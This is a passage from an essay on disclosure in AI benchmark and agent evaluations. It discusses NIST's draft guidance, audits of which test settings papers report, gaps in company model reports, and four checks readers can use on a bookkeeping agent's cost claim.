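An evaluator could follow any of these rules and still leave out the 130 hours that people spent on the bookkeeping jobs. Most of the rules also omit cost, and the data in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* are a good argument for including it. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one helped every model, but it cut the cost of running GPT-5.4 by a third, from $34 to $23, and raised the cost of running GLM-5.1 by 71%, from $12.54 to $21.39.

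The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted broader voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026, so anyone citing it should check for a later version. The draft has evaluators define their objective first and then choose a benchmark that meets it, which is the right order for drawing a boundary. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective and urged NIST to do more on reliability.

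Guidance on testing agents is still scattered. A best-practice document from the international measurement network NAAIMES (2026) excludes tests of agents and safeguards. For advice on designing the harness and the sealed-off test environment for agents, it refers evaluators to other sources, including AI 800-2 and METR's protocol.

### How many reports comply

Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They could get the full text of about a quarter. They could work out which settings applied in 3,052 papers, and 36 of those (1.2%) disclosed every applicable setting. The rate was 2.4% in coding and 1.3% in medicine, while none of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers disclosed them all. The overall rate rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those published in 2026.

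A paper fails the full-disclosure test if it omits even one setting, so the rates for single items are more informative. About 72% of papers described their prompting strategy, but only 21% of those testing a model with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and 18% gave the date of the test. Just 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools disclosed whether the model had any. Some authors probably used a plain chat window and didn't think to mention that the model had no tools.

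A language model extracted these details from the papers. Gringras and Salahshoor compared its judgements with those of two human coders on a sample, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. They cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Of 159 medical papers in leading journals, 97% gave the model version, but only 6% disclosed whether the model had web access. Authors seem to report the details that are easiest to copy down.

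AI companies' own reports have gaps too. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard whose development McCaslin led. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. None met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and specifying what would disprove the conclusion. The companies published all three reports before the standard existed, so the comparison is a baseline, not evidence that they broke any rules. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so typical reports probably had more gaps.

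One of the gaps hid an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, but a reader who saw only the equal scores would have missed a nine-point gain in a dangerous skill.

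ARC Prize hasn't fully followed its own policy. The policy caps the cost of a run on the semi-private games at $10,000, with no stated exception, but the GPT-6 Astra runs cost well over that. ARC Prize also promises in the policy to put a clear harness label on each result, but the table of results to November lacks these labels. Outsiders can notice the first discrepancy only because ARC Prize publishes its costs.

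### Four checks for a reader

Most claims come without a scope statement, so readers have to reconstruct what they can. They can start by checking whether the numerator and denominator refer to the same unit. In the headline about the bookkeeping agent, $5 is the charge for one attempt, while "a week's work" is one finished job. The 40 attempts cost $200 in total and produced six finished jobs, so each finished job cost about $33, excluding wages.

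The next step is to check whether both sides of the comparison have the same boundary. The 480-fold saving compares a bookkeeper's wages with model charges alone. The bookkeeper's 40 hours also include sorting the files, which someone had already done for the agent. Matching the boundaries sometimes increases the AI's measured saving. An accountant would normally check a bookkeeper's reconciliations too, and allowing two hours for each of these checks raises the totals to 420 hours without the agent and 278 with it, so the saving rises slightly, from 32.5% to about 34%.

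The next step is to check how the result changes when the boundary moves one layer in or out. Without the repeated attempts, the success rate is 30%, because 12 of the 40 attempts passed. If the boundary instead expands to include the people, the cost advantage shrinks from 480-fold to about 1.5-fold. The headline should state the boundary when a result changes this much.

The number needed for this check is often missing, but a reader can work out how large it would have to be to overturn the claim. If the company hadn't disclosed the accountant's time, a reader with the other figures could calculate that the agent stops saving labour once checking an attempt takes five and a quarter hours. Anyone who has checked a reconciliation could judge whether it is likely to take that long.

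The last check is whether the evaluator fixed the boundary before seeing the results, as the National Academies did for fusion ignition. The company's engineers had tuned the harness on two of the ten jobs. If the agent completed both, it completed only four of the other eight. A reader should also ask when the company settled on four attempts, because adding attempts until the score looks good would inflate it. A dated test plan would show when the company chose that number.

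### Objections, and a minimum version

Writing a scope statement should take little time, because most of the entries are already in the configuration files and bills for the test. Rerunning the trial or timing bookkeepers on the same jobs would be expensive, but the statement only has to say that nobody did these things.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A company can usually disclose that its harness summarises older steps without publishing the prompt that does it. When a developer withheld details as sensitive and explained why, Reed and colleagues accepted confirmation from an outside party instead. If a company won't let anyone else use its harness, it can still make a claim about its product, but outsiders can't check how much of the result is due to the model.

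Confidentiality can also limit what a tester publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A scope statement should mention when a company has that right over an outside test.

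Voluntary disclosure may not be enough. According to figures that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency recently fell from 58 to 40. Journals and large customers can insist on disclosure more effectively than individual readers can, because they can turn down a paper or a product.

There is good evidence for the objection that people don't read disclosures. DeepSeek stated what its $5.6 million covered, and much of the press ignored it. Authors can also claim more than they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they studied drew conclusions about "AI" in general after testing particular models. So the most important limits belong in the sentence that people will repeat, with the full record available to those who want to check. The record can be worthwhile even if only a few people read it carefully. For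 example, a journalist used ARC Prize's harness labels to correct the misleading GPT-6 Astra comparison.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a minimum scope statement of about two sentences, giving the exact model version, whether the study claims to represent the best available AI or something narrower, and whether reasoning was on. They haven't settled on this minimum yet, since their separate specification treats the version and the test date as essential. Either minimum could suit a study that puts questions to a model, but for an agent, both omit the factors that most changed the $5 claim.

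A better minimum for agents is the model version and harness, the number of tasks completed out of the total, the number of attempts allowed per task, and the largest cost or human contribution left out. For the bookkeeping agent, this also takes two sentences, with the model's exact identifier replacing "this model": "Our agent, running this model in our own harness, completed six of ten bookkeeping jobs with four attempts at each. The $5 is the model charge for one attempt and leaves out 130 hours of human preparation and checking."
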